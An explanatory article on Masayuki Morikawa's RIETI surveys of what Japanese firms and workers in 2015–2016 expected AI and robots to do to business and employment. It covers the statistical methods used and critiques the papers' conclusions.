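# Morikawa's RIETI surveys on what Japanese firms and workers expected from AI and robots

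## Why did RIETI ask firms and workers about AI, and how are the answers analysed?

Between October and December 2015, the Japanese economist Masayuki Morikawa surveyed firms about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and "big data", the business use of very large data sets. Answers came from 3,438 firms. In November 2016, Morikawa surveyed 10,000 individuals, 6,579 of them working, about AI and robots. Both surveys recorded what firms and workers expected the technology to do, at a time when it had barely spread. They did not measure AI's actual effects on sales, hiring or wages.

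Morikawa ran the surveys at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy think tank in Tokyo. RIETI began in 1987 as an internal branch of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, according to RIETI (2009). In 2001 it became an incorporated administrative agency, a public body with its own flexibility over staff and budget, and it claims "a certain degree of independence from the government". It has remained close to the ministry, now the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was its main source of money according to both RIETI (2019) and RIETI (2025). RIETI (2025) also lists the METI annex as the institute's address.

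Morikawa came from the same ministry. Morikawa (2026), *Curriculum Vitae*, lists posts there from 1982, ending with deputy director-general in the Minister's Secretariat. Morikawa was then vice president of RIETI from 2009 to 2020, a period that covers both surveys. The results appeared as discussion papers, which RIETI reviews internally before release. Each carries a notice that the views are the author's and not the institute's, so the results are not government statements. Still, Morikawa was asking whether Japan welcomed robots after spending most of a career at METI, one of the ministries promoting them.

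The government's plans for AI and robots were new when the first questionnaire went out. A council founded in 2014 published the New Robot Strategy in 2015, with a five-year action plan for a "robot revolution". That year, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology also opened an AI research centre. In its main growth programme, the Japan Revitalization Strategy 2015, the government promised to reshape industry and employment through AI, big data and networked devices. Morikawa (2016), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Business and Employment*, contrasted this enthusiasm with how little economic research there was on AI.

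### Three estimates of the jobs at risk

Much of the public debate centred on the estimate in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne started from a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They picked only occupations they felt confident about.

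Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to predict those 70 marks from nine measured traits, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The traits represented the abilities that they thought, in 2013, would be hardest for machines to match. The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations in the data a probability of computerisation, and every job in an occupation that scored above 0.7 counted as high risk. They said explicitly that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, since that also depends on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance.

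David (2015), in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan*, repeated the exercise with Japanese data and put about 55% of jobs at high risk. David marked 69 occupations, 61 of them the same as or very close to Frey and Osborne's, and used a different algorithm to score the 499 occupations in a Japanese careers database. David then combined the scores with the 2010 census to count the workers in each risk class. Temporary workers were far more exposed than others, with 73% of their jobs at high risk. The Japanese figure is rougher than the American one because the careers database had no measures of dexterity or creativity, so David assigned yes-or-no values by judgement. The census also groups many different jobs into categories such as "other general clerical workers", which David thought might have inflated the high-risk share.

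*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) later put the share of automatable jobs much lower, at an average of 9% across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The US figure was also 9%. Japan's was 1.7 percentage points lower, and Morikawa (2017), in *人工知能・ロボットと雇用* ("Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Employment"), rounds it to about 7%.

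Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation, while Arntz and colleagues estimated 9%. The estimates differ because Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same score, although people with the same job title do different tasks. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks scored 98%, so all of them counted as high-risk. Arntz and colleagues pointed out that only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92%, the share is 4%.

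So Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers. They used an international survey of adults that records what each person does at work, assigned Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents by occupation, and estimated how the score varied with a person's tasks, education and other characteristics. They then used that relationship to predict a score for every surveyed worker in the 21 countries, and kept the 70% threshold. Most American jobs score near one end of the scale or the other under the occupation method, but the task method moves scores towards the middle, and most of the jobs that had been above the threshold fall below it.

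A job whose score falls from 92% to 65% is no longer counted, but that doesn't make it safe. A regression's predicted scores also tend to be closer to the average than the scores it was fitted to, so some of the narrowing may come from the method rather than the variety of people's work. Arntz and colleagues based their 9% on Frey and Osborne's scores, which they redistributed among workers, and David reused most of Frey and Osborne's hand-marked occupations. All three figures therefore depend heavily on a few dozen judgements that a small group of researchers made around 2013. The figures also describe only technical potential. Arntz and colleagues noted that job losses could be smaller because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs.

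### Why a survey, and what Morikawa hoped to see in it

The best evidence would have been statistics on which firms used AI and what then happened to their workers, but none existed. Morikawa (2017), in *Who Are Afraid of Losing Their Jobs to Artificial Intelligence and Robots?*, attributed the delay in research to this lack of data, since the technologies were still being developed and had only begun to spread. The few exceptions Morikawa could name were studies of AI patents and of industrial robots. The surveys worked around the problem by asking firms and individuals for their own assessments. This replaces an expert's view of an occupation with the view of somebody inside the firm or the job, who knows the work better but may know much less about the technology.

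Morikawa was looking for what economists call complementarity. A technology complements workers when it raises their value instead of replacing them. In Frey and Osborne's example, legal research software threatens paralegals but helps lawyers. Research had found that earlier computers favoured skilled workers, and later studies added that computers replaced routine tasks in the middle of the skill range. Morikawa hypothesised that AI would have similar effects, so firms with many highly educated employees should expect more good from it, and highly skilled individuals should worry less about their jobs.

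The two surveys led to five texts, which overlap a great deal.

| Text | Date | Subject | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-J-005 | February 2016 | Firms | First version, in Japanese |
| 16-E-066 | April 2016 | Firms | English version, with additions and changes |
| *Economic Inquiry* 55(2) | 2017 | Firms | Journal article |
| 17-J-005 | February 2017 | Individuals | First version, in Japanese |
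| 17-E-069 | May 2017 | Individuals | English version, with additions and changes |

The journal article has a new title, "Firms' Expectations about the Impact of AI and Robotics", but it and 16-E-066 are not separate pieces of evidence. RIETI's web summary of the first firm paper (Morikawa 2016, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Businesses*) swaps the two paper numbers in its closing note. Of the versions of the paper on individuals, only the Japanese one reports how people expected AI and robots to affect their lives in general, as opposed to their jobs.

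### Reading an ordered probit

Much of the analysis simply reports what share of firms, of women or of people in their twenties gave each answer. These shares are hard to interpret when characteristics overlap. If women worry more than men, for example, the reason may be that more of them hold clerical or part-time jobs. To separate overlapping characteristics, Morikawa used the ordered probit, a statistical model for answers that have a natural ranking. It estimates how each characteristic shifts people towards higher or lower answers when the other characteristics in the model stay the same.

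For example, Morikawa coded workers' answers about the future of their own job as 1 for "I might lose my job", 2 for "I don't know" and 3 for "I don't think I will lose my job". In the model, each answer depends on how secure the person feels, which varies continuously and isn't observed directly. People whose feeling of security is below a first cut-off answer 1, those between the first and second cut-offs answer 2, and those above the second answer 3. This feeling depends partly on measured characteristics and partly on everything else about the person, which is modelled as random and normally distributed (the bell curve).

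In symbols, the probability of the lowest answer is

P(lowest answer) = Φ(c − xβ)

where c is the first cut-off, x stands for the person's characteristics, β for the coefficients (the weight of each characteristic), and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A positive coefficient makes xβ larger and c − xβ smaller, so fewer people fall below the cut-off.

Suppose that 30% of a reference group say they might lose their job. On the bell curve, 30% of the area lies below −0.52, so c − xβ = −0.52 for this group. Now suppose other people differ from the group in only one characteristic, whose coefficient is +0.35. Their value is −0.52 − 0.35 = −0.87, and about 19% of the area lies below that, so about 19% of them say they might lose their job. A coefficient of this size is realistic, since Morikawa estimated +0.347 for people who had been to graduate school, compared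 with people who had stopped at senior high school.

The effect of a coefficient of 0.35 in percentage points depends on how the reference group answered. If only 10% of that group had given the lowest answer, the same coefficient would have lowered the share to about 5%, a drop of about 5 points rather than 35. The papers' tables show the sign and relative size of each coefficient, but finding its effect in percentages takes a calculation like this one. Every coefficient is a comparison with a reference category. For individuals, the reference is a man in his forties with a senior high school education, and for firms, it is a manufacturer that sells only within its own city.

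The model assumes that a characteristic can only move people up or down the scale. If one group were more likely than others both to fear for their jobs and to feel safe, because fewer of them were unsure, a single coefficient could not capture that. For individuals, Morikawa also treated "I don't know" as halfway between fear and confidence, which it may not be. He checked this by dropping those answers and running a simpler model on the remaining 4,517 people, and the results were much the same. For firms, he dropped the "don't have any idea" answers on big data and employment from the start. The firm results on employment therefore exclude the nearly half of firms that had no view.

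### Why answers from one moment cannot show cause

Both surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that all respondents answered once, at about the same time. The data can show which variables are correlated, but not which came first or whether one caused the other.

Morikawa acknowledges in the firm paper that causation could run the other way, and gives examples. Firms with many graduates expected more good from AI, perhaps because graduates make AI useful. But these firms may have already decided to use AI and hired young graduates for that purpose. Firms that sell worldwide were also more hopeful, but using data and AI may have helped them expand abroad in the first place. Something outside the model could also explain both a firm's characteristics and its optimism about AI. For example, a fast-growing firm might hire graduates and be optimistic about every new technology, without either directly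 causing the other. Holding other characteristics fixed does not rule this out, because the model can only hold fixed what the questionnaire recorded.

The same goes for individuals. People who went to graduate school may feel safer because of what they learned there, because of the jobs they hold now, or because confident people are more likely to go.

Showing complementarity between AI and skills would take evidence that skilled workers' pay or employment rose relative to that of other workers as AI spread. Morikawa instead had opinions collected before AI spread. Even an experiment that sent people to graduate school at random would show only how education affects people's expectations of AI, not whether those expectations were right. In the body of the firm paper, Morikawa calls complementarity, or causation running in both directions, a "tentative interpretation", but writes more confidently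 in the abstract that "we observe complementarity".

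## What did firms expect AI and robots to do to their business and workforce?

The 2015 firm survey covered management, corporate governance, labour relations and economic policy, and only three of its multiple-choice questions dealt with big data, AI and robots. Tokyo Shoko Research, a research company, posted it to 15,000 listed and unlisted firms, according to the Japanese version of Morikawa's paper, and 22.9% replied. Because the survey was so general, firms with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to reply more often than others. But Morikawa does not compare the firms that replied with the more than three-quarters that did not.

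Small firms hardly appear in the results because Morikawa chose firms that could be matched to METI's annual business survey, which covers firms with 50 or more regular employees, including part-timers (Morikawa 2020, *Heterogeneous Relationships between Automation Technologies and Skilled Labor*). A typical respondent in 2015 had about 165 employees. Of the respondents, 48.1% were manufacturers, 18.6% wholesalers, 11.8% retailers, 11.5% service firms, and 5.8% information and communications firms.

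Firms reported whether they already used big data, intended to, saw no relation to their business or had no idea. They rated how the spread of AI and robots would affect their future business on a five-point scale from "significant positive impact" to "significant negative impact". Finally, they reported whether they expected AI and robots to increase, decrease or not change their own employment, or had no idea.

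The employment question is milder in the Japanese paper than in the English one. The Japanese version is about the long term, and it uses 抑制 (holding employment down) where the English has a "decrease in the number of employees". A firm could choose that answer if it planned to hire fewer people than it otherwise would, even if it didn't expect its workforce to shrink. Morikawa (2019) describes the question as unchanged in a later survey but prints the answer as 減少 ("decrease"), so it isn't certain which word firms saw in 2015.

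### Good for business, bad for jobs

Of the firms surveyed, 27.5% expected AI and robots to have a positive effect on their business, and only 1.3% expected a negative one. The other 71.3% chose "neither positive nor negative". The Japanese wording is closer to "can't say either way", and the question had no separate "don't know" option, so the 71.3% includes both firms that expected no net effect and firms that had no opinion.

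Firms were much more pessimistic about jobs. Of those surveyed, 21.8% expected AI and robots to reduce their workforce, 3.7% expected an increase, 28.6% expected no effect, and 45.8% had no idea. Among the firms that had a view, about 40% expected a decrease and 53% expected no effect.

Few firms had much experience on which to base their expectations. Only 3.0% already used big data. Another 20.5% intended to use it, although Morikawa's text gives this figure as 18.1%, which is the share for manufacturers alone. A further 37.0% saw no relation between big data and their business, and 39.5% did not know.

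In the English paper, Morikawa notes that firms worried about their business also tended to be pessimistic about jobs. This was true of 75% of them, but there were only about 40 such firms. Only the Japanese version gives the full comparison of the two answers. Among firms that expected AI and robots to help their business, 42.1% thought the technology would hold down employment, compared with 13.1% of firms that gave the middle answer on business. Given the size of each group, just over half of all the firms that expected fewer jobs were optimistic about their business.

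The optimists also accounted for nearly all the expected job growth. Of these firms, 12.4% expected to employ more people, compared with 0.5% of the firms in the middle. Firms that saw a use for the technology were more likely to expect some effect on jobs, whether gains or losses. For many of them, needing fewer workers may have been part of the benefit.

### Differences between industries

| Industry | Positive for business | More jobs | No effect on jobs | Fewer jobs | No idea about jobs |
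|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 32.5% | 3.0% | 21.8% | 29.3% | 45.9% |
| Information and communications | 42.3% | 15.9% | 30.7% | 13.8% | 39.7% |
| Wholesale | 18.9% | 2.0% | 30.7% | 13.9% | 53.4% |
| Retail | 20.8% | 1.9% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 43.6% |
| Services | 21.7% | 6.7% | 42.3% | 14.2% | 36.8% |
| Other | 20.0% | 0.7% | 33.3% | 15.6% | 50.4% |
| All | 27.5% | 3.7% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 45.8% |

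Information and communications was the only industry in which more firms expected job growth (15.9%) than job cuts (13.8%). Only 199 of these firms took part, so the gap amounts to about four firms. These firms were also several times as likely as the average firm to expect growth, which is a more solid difference.

Manufacturers were more hopeful about their business than wholesalers, retailers and service firms, but also about twice as likely to expect fewer jobs. One likely reason is that the questions combined AI with robots, which many Japanese factories already used. A car-parts maker could answer with welding robots in mind, while a retailer could be thinking of sales-forecasting software. Morikawa later acknowledged that the 2015 study did not separate the technologies. A subsequent survey found that the technologies differ in how they relate to employees' education.

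Among manufacturers, makers of medical equipment (53.8%) and "other electrical machinery" (52.9%) were the most likely to expect a positive effect on their business. These categories are narrow, so each figure may be based on a small number of firms.

### Which firms were more optimistic?

Industries also differ in firm size and in the people they employ, so Morikawa used ordered probits, the models for ranked answers described earlier, to separate these characteristics. The table below gives the main coefficients. A positive coefficient means a more hopeful answer, and an asterisk marks coefficients that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

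| Characteristic | Effect on business | Effect on own workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates, per percentage point | 0.0218* | 0.0031 |
| University graduates, per percentage point | 0.0009 | 0.0034* |
| Number of employees (logarithm) | 0.0783* | 0.0290 |
| Average age of employees, per year | −0.0166* | 0.0078 |
| Share of women (0 to 1) | −0.0611 | −0.4261* |
| Share of non-regular workers (0 to 1) | 0.0418 | −0.6908* |
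| Sells worldwide, compared with own city only | 0.6601* | 0.2012 |
| Information and communications, compared with manufacturing | 0.0338 | 0.8717* |
| Wholesale, compared with manufacturing | −0.3725* | 0.3790* |
| Retail, compared with manufacturing | −0.2296* | 0.6299* |
| Services, compared with manufacturing | −0.3747* | 0.8788* |
| Firms in the model | 2,643 | 1,466 |

Firms with a higher share of postgraduates among their employees were more optimistic about the effect of AI and robots on their business. If 27.5% of a group of firms expect a positive effect, the model predicts about 35% for otherwise similar firms with a postgraduate share ten percentage points higher. Ten points is a large difference, because postgraduates made up only 2.4% of employees in the average firm. The share of all university graduates had no clear relation to this optimism once the model accounted for postgraduates.

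For jobs, the coefficients for university graduates and postgraduates are almost the same size, 0.0034 and 0.0031. Only the first is significant, because the estimate for postgraduates is four times as uncertain, so the data cannot show whether postgraduates matter more or less than other graduates here. The relation with university graduates is also weak. If 40% of firms with a view expect fewer jobs, the model predicts about 37% for firms whose share of graduates is 27 points higher, a typical difference between firms in the sample.

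The result for graduates also depends on leaving out the undecided firms. In the Japanese version, Morikawa also ran the model with these firms included and counted their answer as "no effect", which raised the number of firms from 1,466 to 2,646. The coefficient for university graduates fell to 0.0020 and was significant only at the 10% level.

Firms with more women or non-regular workers expected worse effects on jobs, and these results were more robust, remaining highly significant in the larger sample. If the share of non-regular workers is 25 percentage points higher, the predicted share of firms expecting cuts rises from 40% to about 47%. Morikawa suggests that AI and robots may harm these workers at their current skill levels. The survey can't confirm this because it covered how many people each firm would employ, not whose jobs would go. A firm with many part-time workers might, for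 example, expect to cut its full-time clerks.

Larger firms and firms with younger employees were more optimistic about how AI and robots would affect their business. The age result reflects the age of the workforce rather than the age of the firm, since controlling for firm age barely changed it. Firms with a labour union were somewhat less optimistic about business (−0.1146), and Morikawa does not explain why. None of these three characteristics was clearly related to expectations about jobs.

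Firms with wider markets were also more optimistic about business, though optimism about jobs showed no such progression. The coefficient for business, relative to firms that sold only in their own city, was 0.2210 for firms selling across a prefecture, 0.2479 across Japan, 0.3544 across Asia and 0.6601 worldwide.

Morikawa linked the answers to METI's data and found no significant relation between a firm's attitude to AI and its productivity or profitability. This result appears only in a footnote to the Japanese paper. Most of the variation between firms remains unexplained. The pseudo R², a measure of fit that is 0 when firms' characteristics explain nothing, was 0.046 for business and 0.072 for jobs.

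### Do the tables support the paper's conclusions?

Morikawa concludes that service-sector firms are generally positive about big data, AI and robots, and that policymakers should therefore pay attention to "AI-using industries" as well as those that produce AI. The evidence is strongest for big data, which 27.7% of service firms and 26.9% of retailers used or intended to use, compared with about 21% of manufacturers. Wholesalers were less interested than manufacturers, with a significant coefficient of −0.2060 in the table, although Morikawa's text describes it as marginally positive.

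The claim that service firms were positive is weak for AI and robots. Far more of them expected good than harm for their business, but this was true of every industry. Outside information and communications, service firms were clearly less positive than manufacturers, both in the raw percentages and after the model adjusted for other characteristics. They were also less likely to expect job cuts and more likely to expect no effect on jobs. This looks more like a belief that AI and robots had little to do with them than like enthusiasm. The abstract of the journal version, *Firms' Expectations about the Impact of AI and Robotics*, leaves out the claim about services.

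The conclusion about skills has more support, at least as a correlation. Morikawa argues that benefiting from AI takes fairly advanced skills, since the coefficients for postgraduates are much larger than those for all graduates. This comparison is fair between individual employees, but firms differ far more in their share of graduates than in their share of postgraduates. For big data, the coefficient is 0.0163 for postgraduates and 0.0061 for all graduates, yet a typical difference between firms in the graduate share goes with a larger change in attitude than a typical difference in the postgraduate share.

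Morikawa then recommends raising the number of employees with postgraduate education, to speed up the spread of AI and "maintain employment opportunities". *Artificial intelligence and employment*, a June 2016 column for the economics site VoxEU, repeats the advice for the population as a whole. The advice goes well beyond the data. It would follow only if postgraduates caused firms to benefit from AI, which Morikawa admits the survey cannot show. The survey gives even less support for the claim about employment, because the share of postgraduates had no significant relation to what firms expected for jobs.

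The column also argues for postgraduate education by citing Morikawa's earlier estimate that its financial return in Japan exceeds 10%. That may be a good reason to expand postgraduate education, but the estimate is based on pay before AI had spread and doesn't show that more postgraduates would protect jobs from AI.

Operating in global markets correlates strongly with optimism about the effect of AI and robots on business, even after adjusting for size, industry and education. Morikawa infers that trade agreements could help AI spread and that AI could in turn promote globalisation. Both are possible, but the survey did not test them.

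### How the labour ministry used the survey

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2017), in a report by a study group on AI and employment, cited the high shares of "don't know" and "not related" answers in Morikawa's 2015 survey. It contrasted them with its own survey of early 2017, in which more than half of firms said they wanted to use AI or big data in the future. The ministry concluded that interest had risen rapidly within a year.

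The results are not directly comparable. The ministry sent its questionnaire to the 10,000 largest firms by number of employees in a commercial database and received 1,375 valid replies (13.8%). Larger firms were already keener on big data in 2015. The ministry also asked about use only at firms that were already considering how to respond to the new technologies, which excluded the 42.9% that had not yet considered anything specific.

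If none of the skipped firms was interested, about 48% of all respondents in 2017 used big data or planned or wanted to, compared with 23.5% in 2015. Interest may well have grown, but the difference in firm size could account for some of the gap.

The ministry's other results resemble Morikawa's. In the full sample, 52.7% of firms expected the technologies to help their business in five to ten years, and 2.7% expected harm. Among the 702 firms that used or wanted to use them and answered the question on jobs, 34.6% expected to employ fewer people as a result and 10.4% expected to employ more. Information and communications was again the only industry where more firms expected to add jobs than to cut them (33.3% versus 20.0%), though only 60 firms in that industry answered.

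The ministry also asked firms why they wanted the technology. Their answers help explain how a firm could be hopeful about its business and still expect fewer jobs. Among firms that mainly wanted to make existing work more efficient, 39.1% expected to employ fewer people and 2.0% expected to employ more. Among those that mainly wanted to create new kinds of business, 28.6% expected to employ fewer and 24.2% expected to employ more.

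The ministry pointed out that fewer jobs need not mean dismissals, because many firms were already short of staff. One insurer told the ministry's interviewers that it had brought AI into its call centre because the work was stressful and people kept leaving. It expected the system to make it easier to recruit people without much product knowledge, and did not expect it to reduce staff numbers.

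## Which workers feared losing their jobs, and did education make a difference?

Firms could estimate how many people they would employ, but not which workers felt at risk. Morikawa asked workers about this directly in the second half of November 2016. Rakuten Research, an online survey company, drew 10,000 people aged 20 or over from a panel of about 2.3 million registered members, using quotas to match the population by sex, age and prefecture.

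The survey had no quota for education, and 46.8% of the respondents had a university or graduate degree. In the 2010 census, only about 17% of people who had finished their education had one (17.7 million of 102.4 million), according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *第70回 日本統計年鑑* ("Japan Statistical Yearbook"). The census includes more old people, who are less likely to have degrees, but even among people aged 25 to 29 the share was well under 40%. In *Occupational Licenses and Labor Market Outcomes*, a separate paper based on the same survey, Morikawa (2017) also acknowledges that an internet survey only reaches people with some computer skills.

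Morikawa asked how people thought AI and robotics would affect the future of their job, without giving a time period. Of the 6,579 respondents who were working, 29.9% said they might lose their job, 38.8% did not think they would, and 31.3% did not know. The second answer is firmer in Japanese than in English, meaning roughly "there is no danger of my job being lost", so some people who felt fairly safe may have chosen "I don't know" instead.

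### Younger workers were more afraid

| Age | Might lose job | Don't think so | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 41.8% | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| 30–39 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 29.8% |
| 40–49 | 30.7% | 35.2% | 34.1% |
| 50–59 | 23.9% | 43.0% | 33.1% |
| 60 or over | 19.9% | 50.2% | 29.8% |

This table differs from the published one because both language versions of Morikawa's paper swap the headings of the last two columns. The swap makes half of the oldest workers seem to have no opinion when in fact they felt safe. In the English version, the column headed "I don't think I will lose my job" never rises above 34.1%, yet the overall share for that answer is 38.8%, and an average can't be higher than all the numbers in it. The Japanese version also has a row of totals, with 31.3% under "no danger" and 38.8% under "don't know", the reverse of the paper's own table by sex and education.

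The regressions confirm which table is right. When Morikawa dropped the "don't know" answers, 4,517 workers remained, so 2,062 had given that answer, which is 31.3% of 6,579. If 38.8% had not known, only about 4,030 would have remained. (The English text puts the number at 4,725, which fits neither share, but the tables in both versions have 4,517.)

Age was more strongly related to the answers than any other variable in the basic model. Compared with workers in their forties, the coefficient was −0.2419 for people in their twenties and +0.3653 for those aged 60 or over, where a positive number means feeling safer. Morikawa considers this natural because the technology will spread gradually. The question gave no time period, so "the future of your job" could mean forty years to a 25-year-old and only a few years to a 63-year-old. The two could answer differently even if they had identical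 jobs and the same views on AI, so the results don't show that young people were in jobs that are easier to automate.

### Contract, occupation and industry

For these groups, Morikawa published only ordered probit coefficients, adjusted for sex, age, education and field of study, and no percentages. The last column of the table below converts each coefficient into the share of the group who would fear losing their jobs if 30% of the comparison group did. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

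| Group | Compared with | Coefficient | Fearful, if 30% of comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time employees | Regular employees | −0.1956* | 37% |
| Temporary agency workers | Regular employees | −0.1879* | 37% |
| "Entrusted" employees | Regular employees | −0.2913* | 41% |
| Managers | Clerical workers | 0.2712* | 21% |
| Professionals and engineers | Clerical workers | 0.2282* | 23% |
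| Production workers | Clerical workers | −0.1000 | 34% |
| Health care and welfare | Manufacturing | 0.2524* | 22% |
| Education | Manufacturing | 0.2224* | 23% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishery | Manufacturing | 0.3022* | 20% |
| Information and communications | Manufacturing | −0.0225 | 31% |

"Entrusted" employees (*shokutaku*) are often people rehired after retirement. The survey included only 128 of them and only 67 people in agriculture, forestry and fishery, so the estimates for both groups are rough.

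The coefficients for contract employees (−0.0416) and for casual workers, whom the paper calls temporary employees (−0.0763), were not significant, so Morikawa's conclusion that non-regular employees in general saw more risk is too broad. Company executives and the self-employed also did not differ clearly from regular employees. Workers in information and communications were no more confident than those in manufacturing, even though information and communications firms had been the most hopeful about jobs a year earlier.

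Morikawa added contract, occupation and industry to the model one at a time, so the results overlap. Nurses, for example, affect the coefficient for professionals in one model and for health care in another, and the data can't show whether occupation or industry matters more.

The same models explain the difference between women and men. In the basic model, women felt less safe than men, with a small but significant coefficient of −0.0746. The difference was no longer significant once Morikawa added type of contract (p = 0.650) or occupation (p = 0.417). In the survey, 1,405 of the 2,758 working women (51%) were non-regular employees, compared with 689 of the 3,821 men (18%). The national pattern was similar, with 13.67 million of about 24.4 million female employees and 6.48 million of about 29.3 million male employees in non-regular work, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Summary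 of 2016 Annual Average (II Detailed Tabulation)*. In 2015 census figures published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 26% of employed women did clerical work, compared with 14% of employed men.

Women and men in the same kind of job gave similar answers, but more women worked in jobs where people felt less secure. Even before any adjustment, nearly equal shares of women and men feared losing their jobs (30.3% and 29.5%). They differed mainly in that fewer women were confident of keeping their jobs (34.4% against 41.9%) and more were unsure (35.2% against 28.5%).

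### Were more educated workers less afraid?

| Education | Might lose job | Don't think so | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | 26.1% | 55.2% | 18.6% |
| University | 31.1% | 40.2% | 28.7% |
| Junior college | 28.7% | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Vocational school | 28.8% | 39.1% | 32.2% |
| Senior high school | 29.7% | 33.6% | 36.7% |
| Primary or junior high school | 29.6% | 31.9% | 38.5% |

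Education made little difference to whether workers feared losing their jobs. Postgraduates were only 3.6 percentage points less likely than high-school graduates to fear this, and the gap could be due to chance because the survey included just 536 postgraduates, some of them not working. University graduates were slightly more fearful than high-school graduates. The share who felt confident about their jobs was 21.6 points higher among postgraduates than among high-school graduates, and the share who did not know was about half as large. The news site Quartz pointed out in 2017 that less educated workers were not much more afraid but were far more often unsure.

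These shares are unadjusted, and age may hide part of the link between education and fear of job loss. Younger people in Japan are more likely to have degrees and were also more fearful, so graduates would probably seem somewhat less afraid if compared with non-graduates of the same age. Morikawa's regressions adjust for age but have a different problem with education.

Morikawa's model ranks "I don't know" between fear and confidence. This suits the age results fairly well because the share of unsure people was similar at every age. Education, however, mostly changed how many people were unsure. Applying the model's coefficient for postgraduates (+0.347) to high-school graduates' answers predicts that 19% of postgraduates would be fearful, 34% unsure and 47% confident. The actual shares were 26%, 19% and 55%. Other characteristics account for some of the mismatch, but a single coefficient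 could not halve the unsure share while leaving the fearful share almost unchanged, so much of the postgraduates' greater certainty appears in the model as lower fear.

The same assumption hides a difference between university and high-school graduates. University graduates were more likely to feel safe and also slightly more likely to feel afraid, because fewer of them were unsure. These differences push the coefficient in opposite directions, so it was small and insignificant (0.060).

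Morikawa checked the result by leaving out people who answered "don't know". Among the rest, 68% of postgraduates felt safe, compared with 53% of high-school graduates, and the gap was 13.9 points after adjusting for other characteristics. For university graduates, the adjusted gap was 3.4 points, significant only at the 10% level. The postgraduate result therefore doesn't depend on treating "don't know" as a middle answer. But the check excludes more than a third of high-school graduates and fewer than a fifth of postgraduates, so the gap could disappear if most of the excluded high-school graduates would have felt safe after thinking about it.

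Comparing workers who answered "I might lose my job" with those who gave either of the other two answers would test more directly who was afraid, but Morikawa does not report this comparison. There is good evidence that postgraduates were more confident about their jobs, but much weaker evidence that they were less afraid of losing them.

### Science degrees, vocational schools and licences

Among people with degrees, those who had studied natural science, which here includes engineering and medicine, felt somewhat safer (+0.0845). Morikawa attributes this to better analytical skills, and the abstract emphasises science and engineering. But the result is fragile. It was significant at the 5% level in the basic model, but only at the 10% level once Morikawa accounted for occupational licences, and it was no longer significant even at that level when he also dropped the "don't know" answers.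 Doctors and pharmacists, who count as science graduates, may also explain part of the result, since they may feel safe for reasons that have little to do with analytical skill.

Vocational schooling was more clearly related to confidence than university education was (coefficient +0.1456, significant at the 1% level). Morikawa infers that graduates of these schools, which train people for particular occupations, saw their skills as hard to replace. The result doesn't fit a pattern in which people feel safer with each level of education.

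Respondents first reported whether they had a work qualification, other than an ordinary driving licence, and whether they used it in their current job. They then answered the same questions about licences that the law requires for a job, such as those of doctors, nurses, lawyers and barbers. Of all workers, 22.7% used a legally required licence and another 14.9% used only a certificate, which shows skill but isn't legally required for the work.

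People who used either kind of licence felt their jobs were slightly safer (+0.0670). Morikawa suggests that licences may reflect specialised skill, or that the law may protect their holders by keeping competitors out. When Morikawa split the two groups, only the coefficient for legally required licences was significant, which Morikawa takes as support for the legal protection explanation.

Only one of the estimates for required licences and certificates was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two estimates differ significantly from each other. The coefficient was 0.0822 for required licences and 0.0543 for certificates, a difference smaller than the standard error of either. If 30% of workers without a licence feared for their jobs, the model would predict about 27% for those with a required licence and 28% for those with a certificate.

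Licensed work may also be harder to automate. In health care and welfare, 57.8% of workers used a legally required licence, compared with 10.0% in manufacturing, but Morikawa never put licences and industry in the same model. Barbers need a licence in Japan, yet Frey and Osborne gave them a probability of computerisation above 80%. If licensed barbers felt as safe as licensed nurses, legal protection would be a more convincing explanation, but nobody can check this because the survey did not record which licence people held.

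Morikawa's licence paper has better evidence that legal restrictions matter for pay. After adjusting for age, education, industry and working hours, men who used a required licence earned about 30 log points more than men without any qualification, and men who used a certificate earned about 17 more. Among women, the figures were 25 and 12. Small log point differences are close to percentages. These results cover earnings in 2016 and don't show how AI would affect them.

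In *Assessing the impact of AI and robotics on job expectations using Japanese survey data*, a 2017 column, Morikawa concludes that adaptable skills from higher education complement AI and robotics, as in the firm survey, and that Japan should invest in both postgraduate education and the personal skills needed in human services. But the question about job loss can't distinguish workers who expected AI to make their skills more valuable from workers who expected it to leave their jobs alone, because both would have answered that they didn't expect to lose their jobs. Only the first group would be an example of complementarity.

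### What people wanted machines to do

Whether a job survives also depends on whether customers accept a machine in place of a person. Morikawa therefore also asked all 10,000 respondents which household tasks they would like AI and robots to take over, and which services they needed humans rather than robots to provide. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked to each question.

| Would like machines to do at home | Share | Need humans to provide | Share |
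|---|---|---|---|
| General housework | 58.6% | Child care | 58.9% |
| Care of the elderly and sick | 47.1% | Medical care | 56.3% |
| Shopping | 28.9% | Education | 47.5% |
| Child rearing | 8.5% | Care of the elderly and sick | 37.9% |
| None of these | 21.5% | Haircuts and beauty services | 29.7% |
| | | Driving | 21.8% |

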